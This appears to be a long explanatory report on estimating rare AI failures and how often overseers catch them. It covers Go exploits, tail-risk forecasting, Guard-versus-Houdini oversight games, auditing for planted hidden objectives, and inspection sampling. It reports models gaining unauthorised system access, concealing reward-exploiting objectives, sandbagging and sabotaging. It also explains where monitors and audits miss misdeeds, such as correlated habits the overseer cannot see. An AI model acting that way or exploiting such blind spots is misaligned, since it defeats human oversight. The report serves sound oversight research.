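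Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the broader criticism that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. The Bayes calculation needs an estimate of how often a test would catch a problem that exists, and for many of these tests nobody has a reliable estimate.

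Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

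Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed some. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. That incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

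The search found all four known incidents, which gives some indication of its detection rate. If that rate had been below about 47%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all four. This assumes that undiscovered incidents would be about as easy to find as the known ones. They might be harder, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like, and all four came from tests built by the same partner.

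### Exploitability

Unlike these counts, exploitability accounts for an opponent who looks for the system's weak points. It compares the best opponent's result against a player with the result that opponent could get against perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. A perfect player chooses each move at random a third of the time, and no opponent can average more than 0 against it. If a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average of 0.1 points a game. No other strategy averages more against this player, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

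In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Against opponents who choose at random, that player averages 0, the same as a perfect player, so no number of games against such opponents would reveal the difference.

Playing well against ordinary opponents and being hard to exploit are separate goals, and methods that achieve one may fail at the other. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kind of search AlphaZero uses excels at games where both players can see everything but cannot minimise exploitability in games with hidden information, such as poker. Methods designed to minimise exploitability typically can't handle games with a very large number of possible moves.

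The 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo is a poor measure of exploitability. An equally strong player would win about half the games, so a 3.5% win rate alone doesn't show that ELF OpenGo can be exploited. The result is alarming because such a weak player achieved it with an attack designed for another program, which suggests that an attack designed for ELF OpenGo would win far more often. Kellin Pelrine's much better record against Leela Zero also suggests this, although Leela Zero used less search in those games.

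How often a flaw causes a loss depends on how often play reaches the positions where it matters. Suppose a program misplays one kind of position 90% of the time, and the position arises in one ordinary game out of 10,000. The program will lose about one game in 11,000 because of this flaw. If an opponent can steer nine games out of ten into that kind of position, the same program will lose 81% of its games because of it.

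Some failures stay rare because nobody can bring them about. An error that occurs only when a particular hardware fault coincides with a particular calculation may be beyond any user's control. Language model failures are often easier to provoke, since users choose the words the model responds to. An overseer can also provoke failures in order to find them. In the example above, a tester who sampled ordinary games at random would need about 11,000 to see one loss, but a tester who could set up the position would see the problem almost at once.

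One proposal is to measure both kinds of performance by reporting the highest-ranked player that a program beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked player who beats it more than 60% of the time. KataGo beats the best human professionals, but the adversary that usually beats KataGo ranks at about 17 kyu. The gap between those ranks shows a weakness that a single rating would not show.

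### Forecasting failures from clean tests

Developers often want to know how a model will behave over far more uses than they can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast failures even if none has appeared in testing.

A language model can give different responses to the same query, so a pass or fail on one response is weak evidence of how likely the model is to fail. The researchers therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but a single trial would almost certainly record a pass.

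The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set, and convert each one into a score, -log(-log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out what fraction of the test queries scored at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of those fractions.
4. Extend the line to the fraction of interest, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

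The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of very different distributions come to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape is the Gumbel distribution, in which case the points should fall approximately on a line.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the tenth riskiest has a probability of 0.001%. From the tenth riskiest query to the riskiest, -log p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, so a tenfold increase in rarity multiplies it by 0.6. If this pattern continues, the forecast is as follows.

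| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 8.3% | Forecast |

One response to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably have shown no failures. Yet the worst query in 100,000 would probably produce a failure about once in 12 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was that close 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

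A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50. But the method of Jones and colleagues did better than a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the ten riskiest. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

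Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes much less computation than generating and judging many responses. In a smaller test that generated many responses, the method's predictions of whether any query would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under 100,000 sets of instructions. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not reflect what it would do when free to act.

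The forecasts can also help a tester choose between a few good attempts and many poor ones. In one case, a larger model wrote more effective attacks than a smaller, cheaper one, but the forecast correctly predicted that ten times as many queries to the smaller model would produce a more effective attack. Across 223 such choices, the forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

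### Estimating a rare response

To forecast risk from real responses, a tester needs to know how likely each query is to produce a harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show how misleading a single response can be. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without tricks to get past their safeguards, and compared each model's default response with 10,000 randomly varied ones.

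| Model | Requests with a harmful default response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe if each gets one chance to respond, but not if each gets 10,000.

Generating thousands of responses to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful responses more often, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. They collect responses from this version and use an AI judge to decide which are harmful. They give each harmful response a weight, equal to the chance that the original model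 would produce it divided by the chance that the unsafe version would. They then add up the weights and divide by the total number of responses to estimate how likely the original model is to respond harmfully.

For instance, suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those. The original model's probability of a harmful response is then half of 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 responses from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

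In the experiments, this method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer. That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were far below one in a million, because 10,000 responses would usually contain no example of an event that rare. The method can also miss a type of harm the original model produces but the unsafe version does not.

The researchers then had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A user could use the riskier wording by accident, and someone looking for it would need little skill.

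Researchers can combine estimates for many queries to predict the worst risk among new ones. Angell and colleagues did this successfully, using 30% of the reworded requests to predict results for the other 70%. But they divided the reworded requests at random, so different wordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

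### Where the forecasts break down

Both methods assume that the test queries are a fair sample of those the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues studied what happens when the number of queries grows, but not when their content changes. People may find new uses for a model after its release, and earlier queries will then be a poor guide to later ones.

Even with a fair sample, a forecast can miss a failure that has a rare and specific trigger. Suppose a model behaves well unless a query contains a phrase that appears once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not include the phrase, so the forecast would extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in the test, which have nothing to do with the failure.

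The choice of judge also matters. Angell and colleagues caution that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't recognise. More efficient sampling does not solve this, because the judge would classify every such response as safe. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator often could not use it. They tested it on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering, not on long tasks carried out by AI agents.

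Updating the forecast after release would help with some of these problems. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries as they arrive, which would keep the sample current and show whether the risk was rising. This works best if changes are gradual enough to detect before a serious failure.

A determined attacker causes more trouble because it learns from each attempt and changes the next one. Testers can imitate this by searching for queries that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and can miss real ones if testers look in the wrong place or stop too soon. Testers could easily have stopped too soon with the Go adversary, because its early record against KataGo with search would have led them to forecast a chance of winning close to zero.

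## How often weaker AI overseers succeed

Language models can play both the overseer and the overseen system in a contest, so researchers can count how often each side wins. Engels and colleagues did this with 14 models available in early 2025, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. Models took turns as the Guard, which oversees, and the Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard.

The results form a grid of how often each Guard beat each Houdini. The researchers used it to estimate each model's two Elo ratings for each game, choosing the ratings whose predicted win rates came closest to the real ones.

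The ratings of general ability came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377. With a gap of 274 points, the Elo formula predicts that people will prefer the lowest-rated model's answer to the highest-rated model's about 17% of the time. The ratings measure ability only roughly, because people vote for the answers they like.

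### From general ability to skill at a game

Engels and colleagues expect skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some threshold g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and becoming slightly more able makes no difference. Above a second threshold g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between the thresholds, skill rises in a straight line:

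game rating = E₁ + α(g - g₁)

Here g is the model's general rating, E₁ is the game rating of a model that can't play, and the slope α is the number of points the game rating rises for each additional point of general rating.

The slope has a large effect on the overseer's chances. Suppose a Guard is evenly matched with a Houdini of the same general ability, then faces one that is 400 general points stronger. If the Houdini's slope is 0.5, its lead in the game is 200 points and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If the slope is 2, the lead is 800 points and the Guard wins about 1% of the time.

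The researchers first tried the idea on a simple counting game where players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed all three stages, with some irregularity among the weakest models. In the oversight games, the researchers included a flat stage only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

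### The four games

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and the other five are villagers, who act as the Guards. Each night the Mafia member eliminates somebody, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. More capable models did better in both roles, but the Guards' ratings rose faster with capability.

In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard judges the winner from the transcript. Judges improved with general ability but debaters did not, partly because the design makes one debater's gain the other's loss. Two further sets of questions gave similar results, but neither role improved much on a third, made up of yes-or-no questions. The design also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two capable systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

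In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a short program. It wins if the program passes its ordinary tests, gives a wrong result on one input the Houdini chose, and does not make the Guard suspicious. The Houdinis' ratings rose more steeply than the Guards' but started lower. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards.

Some of those Guard wins involved no oversight. A Houdini that failed five times to produce a working backdoor lost before the Guard had seen anything. More capable Houdinis won more often because they failed less at this stage, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The Guard's win rate therefore includes wins that came from Houdini's incompetence, and that part will disappear as models improve. The rules also don't penalize false alarms, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would never lose.

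Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model, the Houdini, plays an AI system trying to escape, and another, the Guard, plays its monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and then rules on whether the system escaped. Models with greater general ability did better as Guards but performed at roughly the same level as Houdinis. Engels and colleagues caution that a model able to describe an escape might be unable to carry one out. The game also has no score to check the narrator's ruling against.

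### Oversight in a chain

If the target is too strong for the overseer, a chain of intermediate models might help. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model is trusted to oversee the next, and so on up to the target.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

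P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

A 3.5% chance of winning each try is valuable to a weak player that has many tries and needs only one win. It is almost useless when every step must succeed, because two steps at 3.5% each would both succeed only about once in 800 attempts. Even ten steps with an 80% chance each will all succeed only 11% of the time.

Adding a step makes each step easier because it narrows the gap between neighbouring models, but it also adds another success probability to multiply. Suppose the target is 800 general points above the first Guard, both slopes are 1, and the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the players have equal general ability. The formula then gives these results.

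| Steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, but extra steps can help only when overseers already have an advantage. If the game favours neither side, extra steps lower the chance of success from 0.99% with one step to 0.83% with two and 0.33% with four. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in that case.

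The researchers ran single games and calculated the success rates for chains by multiplication, which assumes that the result of one step doesn't affect the chances at the next. Real errors might compound, or a later overseer might catch what an earlier one missed. A bigger assumption is that a model that has lost to its Guard is then fit to oversee others. Losing in these games means that a Guard spotted a backdoor or voted out the right player, which doesn't make the loser trustworthy.

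If a developer must repeat the whole process for each new system and any failure is permanent, even a 99% chance of success each time leaves only a 50% chance of never having failed after 69 repetitions.

### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied the formula to their four games, using each game's fitted lines and the number of steps that gave the best result. For a target 400 general points above the first Guard, they calculated these chances of success.

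| Game | Modelled chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These rates are extrapolated. No two of the tested models were 400 points apart, so any chain of that length extends beyond the range of the data.

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Debate's 51.7% success rate makes it look safer than it is. Such a verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, so it should barely change anyone's mind about which debater was right. A Guard that caught 10% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of sound programs would have a likelihood ratio of 10 for each report. Its rare objections would be worth far more than the judge's frequent successes, but the game's scoring doesn't measure how often the Guards would have raised false alarms.

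The Guard's 9.4% chance in Wargames probably has little to do with the 400-point gap, because the game seems to have favoured the Houdini from the start. Houdinis gained almost nothing from general ability in that game, so the Guard would presumably have done nearly as badly against a Houdini of equal ability.

### How the curve can mislead

A rating curve can fail badly at large skill gaps. In Go, anyone who had plotted general skill against results would have ruled out the adversary's wins over KataGo. The adversary had practised at length against its target, whereas the Guards had no such practice. The Guards' results therefore measure how well a model oversees when simply asked to, and an overseer that had searched for a particular system's weaknesses might do much better.

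The curve could also be too optimistic. An overseen system could exploit a blind spot in its overseer, as the adversary did with KataGo, and would then win more often than its rating predicts. The Houdinis in the study misbehaved only because they were instructed to, and Engels and colleagues suggest that models trained to deceive would make a more realistic test. In Backdoor Code, the line was fitted to models whose backdoors became more reliable but no subtler. If more capable models also learn to write subtler ones, the Guards' chances will fall faster than the line predicts.

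### Looking for an unknown flaw

Unlike a Guard in these games, someone examining a new model often doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Researchers test how well auditors cope with this by planting a flaw in a model and asking people or AI agents to identify it.

In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model. The model had learned to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train models, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective.

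Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that attempted the same task. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to inspect its internal activity. Working alone, the agent succeeded 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped considering others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

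If runs were independent, four would give a 43% chance that at least one had the answer. Pooling more runs should raise that chance, unless the agents tend to settle on the same wrong ideas or the pooling process discards correct answers along with wrong ones.

Anthropic had also used this exercise while developing the agent, so the result may overstate the agent's ability. The agent was not clearly weaker than the model it was investigating, so the figures show that concealed flaws are hard to find even without a large difference in ability.

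AuditBench extends the exercise to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. All were also trained not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it admitted to it on about 51% of prompts before this training, and on about 2% after the more effective of two training methods.

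The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and probably more capable model than its targets. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside its usual chat format.

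Allowing ten guesses makes the success criterion lenient. An auditor that names the real flaw along with nine imaginary ones counts as successful, but someone would still have to work out which of the ten is real.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

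Repeating an investigation is a poor substitute for using a better method, as the results for one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, show. In one version of the model with this bias, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 investigations when it relied on conversation, but in 15 of 16 with either of two tools that supplied varied prompts.

Tools could also make the agent worse. One tool made targets more inclined to confess, even to faults they did not have, so the agent wasted time on false leads and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model's planted behaviour was growing enthusiasm, and summaries of its conversations directly described this, but the agent reported excessive agreement with users.

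### Averages that hide the evidence

A low success rate sometimes comes from how an auditor combines evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran a light form of Anthropic's pre-release audit.

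The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual conversations, however, the auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two. It lost that evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder bad behaviour. A human researcher who read some of the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

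The automated auditor had already achieved the rare wins, but it obscured them by averaging its results across conversations. A single conversation in which a model says it intends to sabotage the company deserves far more weight than an average over thousands gives it. The task was easier than a real investigation might be, because the saboteurs acted openly and the researcher knew that some of the five models might be saboteurs.

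Human auditors can fail too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team of auditors examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly and had accused all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the false accusations show why counting the flaws an overseer finds is not enough to judge it.

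Two newer methods try to get the information from the model itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on using hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known planted behaviour, until it made each version describe its own behaviour. They then attached it to models with behaviours that were not in its training. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool.

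The add-on produced reports of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from the underperforming models in Taylor and colleagues' exercise, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not underperform. If those rates are typical, one such report should raise the probability that a model is deliberately underperforming from 50% to about 68%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to settle the question. On a reconstruction of the model with the hidden objective, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on. It never brought out the objective that connected them, so an overseer could have corrected several of the behaviours without removing the objective.

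*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Agents with these translations were better at finding the hidden objective than agents without them, and could find it without access to the training data. The translations sometimes contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

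### Telling a monitor what to check

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found a task on which overseers' misses were due in large part to something other than a lack of capability. Nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, monitored an assistant that served several customers and had to decide whether its answer to one customer had leaked another's data.

Some leaks are impossible to detect from the answer alone. If the assistant gives a plausible address, nothing in the text reveals whose address it is. Others are obvious, as when a customer asks for a delivery address and receives a blood type. Xu measures the difference with a number called the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when leaks and proper answers look exactly alike, and 1 when no answer could be either. The best accuracy that any monitor can reach from a single answer, however capable it is, is

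1/2 + TV/2

Accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of proper answers approved, so a monitor that guesses or approves everything scores 50%.

When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best scored 70%. Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind for the request. Among the seven models tested both ways, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. When TV was 0, the extra sentence made no difference, as the formula requires.

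Xu found no sign that more capable models had smaller shortfalls (the rank correlation was 0.15). But with nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Xu withdrew an earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability, and capability may still explain some of the 16.2 points that remained. The leaks were also accidental, and the monitors might have differed more against a system trying to hide them.

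Detecting the less obvious leaks takes more information. Xu ran the same request again with a different customer's data in the system, so that a changed answer would reveal a leak. Monitors given both answers and a rule for comparing them averaged 90.0%. When they had to predict the second answer, they scored 50.4%, no better than guessing.

Monitors given a precise instruction miss faults it doesn't cover. When they compared only the requested item, they caught 99.7% of the leaks in that item but only 1.4% of those elsewhere in the answer. When told to object to any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but wrongly flagged 75.7% of the proper answers. The method also gave uneven results on a second task, detecting whether a model changed its verdict on a claim to match the user's opinion. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the monitor, and the comparison rule made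 GPT-4o worse at the task.

The first version of Xu's test had a flaw that AI checkers missed. Two leading models reviewed all 40 scenarios and concluded that nobody could detect the leaks from a single answer. A simple count then showed that in 25 of 28 comparable scenarios, the leaked value was the larger or later of the two values, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the request. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

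## How occasional detection adds up across many checks

An overseer that misses most faults may still catch a system that commits many of them. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have long worked on a version of this problem, because they can examine only part of what they oversee, and they expect to find very little wrong.

### Looking for one bad record

Auditors worried about something rare and serious, such as fraud, can use discovery sampling, which aims for a good chance of finding at least one case rather than an estimate of how many there are. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a guide from the US government's audit office, gives an example with 500 records. The auditors consider a 1% error rate intolerable and want a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the rate is that high. That rate would mean five bad records, so the auditors need to check a random sample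 of 225.

The auditors check the sample until they find an error or reach the end. If they find one, they may extend the review to all 500 records. If they find none, they conclude that the error rate is below 1%.

A sample of 225 is nearly half the records, but for a very large set with the same 1% error rate, 299 checks would be enough, however many records there were. The US food-safety agency FSIS uses the formula for this case in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). It is the same formula as for independent tries, with the violation rate as the chance of success.

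If the number of bad records stays the same while the total grows, however, auditors have to check roughly the same share of the total. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of five bad records, that share is about 45%, or 22,500 of 50,000 records. An overseer worried about a handful of serious misdeeds among millions of actions would therefore learn little from a random sample of a few hundred.

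### Counting containers of uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to verify that nobody has diverted material from peaceful use. Its inspectors start from an amount of material that they would not want to lose unnoticed, and work out how many containers somebody would have to tamper with to get it. The number of containers to check is then

n = N(1 - β^(1/D))

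Here N is the number of containers, D is the number a thief would have to tamper with, and β is the acceptable chance that the sample misses every tampered container.

IAEA (1982), a technical manual for inspectors, describes a fuel plant with 12,000 containers of 20 kg of uranium each. To steal 1,500 kg, a thief would have to empty 75 of them. Checking 470 containers, or about 4%, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 75.

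The agency often accepts lower odds. The common planning levels in the IAEA's safeguards glossary are 20%, 50% and 90%, and reaching them at this plant would take 36, 111 and 363 checks. An inspection planned at the 20% level will usually miss a theft.

The manual shows that a thief can't improve the odds by stealing from several parts of the plant. Suppose the thief takes 600 kg from each of two groups of containers and the remaining 300 kg from three others. The chance of escaping notice is about 30% in each of the first two groups, but only 4.4% across the whole plant. A thief who takes 40% of the target from one group escapes notice there with probability 0.05^0.4, or 30%. Multiplying these chances over all the groups gives about 5%, however the thief divides the theft.

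Taking less from each container doesn't clearly help the thief either. A thief who removes a fifth of the uranium from each container has to steal from 375 containers instead of 75, so inspectors need to check only 96 to have the same chance of picking one with uranium missing, though they need a more precise instrument. For planning, the manual assumes that an instrument always detects a shortfall above a set threshold and never detects a smaller one.

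Many measurements together can reveal shortfalls that are too small to notice individually. Suppose the thief takes 125 grams from every container, and the inspectors' measurements have a typical random error of 1 kg. No single measurement would reveal the theft, but the average of 400 measurements has a typical error of only 50 grams, so a shortfall of 125 grams starts to become detectable. This works only for random error. If the scale always reads 125 grams too high, more measurements will not reveal the theft.

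An AI system that recommended one company's products slightly too often would present a similar problem, because no single answer would reveal the bias. Averaging across many answers suits a slight, widespread fault like this, although it hid the evidence in Treutlein and colleagues' audit, where a few conversations were damning on their own.

The inspectors know roughly how much uranium a thief would want, so a thief who wants to conceal the theft better has to tamper with more containers. An AI overseer may lack this advantage, because an AI system might need only one action to do serious harm.

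### Adding the detection rate

The figures of 470 and 96 checks hold only if inspectors recognise a falsified container when they examine it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard for US public companies, distinguishes the risk of drawing an unlucky sample from the risk that an auditor reads a document and fails to recognise a misstatement in it. The second risk remains even if the auditor examines every item.

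Researchers have proposed reviewing a sample of an AI system's actions as one part of AI control, which Shah and colleagues describe as limiting harm even if the model is misaligned. With a weak reviewer, both the audit rate, a, and the detection rate, d, will be well below 100%. The overseer catches a bad action only by selecting it and then recognising it, so the chance of catching any one bad action is a × d, and the chance of missing it is 1 - ad. If the system takes m bad actions and the outcomes are independent, the overseer misses all of them with probability (1 - ad)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

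1 - (1 - ad)^m

Suppose the overseer reviews 1% of actions at random and recognises 5% of the bad ones it reviews. It then has a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, of catching any given bad action.

| Bad actions | Average number caught | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

As a rule of thumb, the chance of at least one catch reaches 95% when the average number of catches reaches 3, which takes about 3/(ad) bad actions. Doubling either the audit rate a or the detection rate d halves the number needed. An overseer that reviewed everything with the same 5% detection rate would need about 60 bad actions. One that never missed a fault but reviewed only 1% of actions would need about 300. Pistillo and colleagues give 0.01% as an upper limit for the share of internal AI agents' actions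 that humans review. At that audit rate and a 5% detection rate, it would take about 600,000 bad actions, although companies don't select the actions they review at random.

The formula uses the number of bad actions, but the overseer has to review good ones too. If 6,000 bad actions are hidden among 600,000 actions, a 1% audit means reading 6,000 actions. If they are hidden among 6 billion, the overseer has to read 60 million for the same 95% chance.

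Even with a 95% chance of catching at least one bad action, the overseer misses about 5,997 of the 6,000 in the example. The value of the three it catches depends on whether they lead anyone to stop the system or look for the rest.

### Three meanings of a 5% detection rate

An average detection rate isn't enough for the formula, because very different situations can have the same average. Suppose the overseer reviews everything, so that the audit rate doesn't affect the result.

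An overseer with a 5% chance of recognising each misdeed has a 95% chance of catching at least one if the system commits 60 separate misdeeds.

Now suppose that a tenth of all misdeeds are of a kind that the overseer recognises in half of its reviews, and that it never recognises the rest. The average detection rate is still 5%. But if the system commits one misdeed, chosen at random, and the overseer reviews it 60 times, the chance of catching it is only 10%. The reviews will almost certainly expose a misdeed of the recognisable kind, usually within the first few, but no number of reviews will expose any other.

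Finally, suppose the system commits only the kind of misdeed that the overseer never recognises. Its chance of being caught is zero, whether it commits 60 or 60,000. The overseer's 5% average was correct for the whole range of misdeeds, but it doesn't apply to the ones this system chose.

If a system chooses at random each time between misdeeds the overseer can see and ones it can't, the mixture doesn't lower the overseer's odds. But a system with one bad habit may repeat it in 60 different tasks. If the overseer can't see that habit, the misses are correlated, and checking all 60 tasks is no better than checking one.

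An overseer might not be able to tell from its own results which situation it is in. A long run without a catch could mean that the system is behaving well or that the overseer can't detect any of its misdeeds. Testing the overseer on planted faults would help, but only if the tester reports results for each kind of fault, because the average detection rate would be 5% in all three situations.

### When more reviews bring diminishing returns

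Real faults are unlikely to divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. Schaeffer and colleagues studied repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get past models' safeguards. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But when problems vary in difficulty, the average chance across many of them often falls only as a power law, n^(-b), where n is the number of attempts and b is a constant.

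Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the constant b depends on how many problems have a chance of success close to zero. The more such problems there are, the smaller b is and the slower the improvement.

The same mathematics applies to an overseer that reviews faults repeatedly. Suppose the chance of recognising a fault on one review varies evenly from fault to fault between 0 and 10%, again with an average of 5%. Then b is 1, so cutting the share of missed faults to a tenth takes about ten times as many reviews.

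| Share of faults found | Reviews needed if every fault has a 5% chance | Reviews needed if chances vary from 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 199 |
| 99% | 90 | 999 |
| 99.9% | 135 | 9,999 |

If b were 0.5, a tenfold cut would take a hundred times as many reviews.

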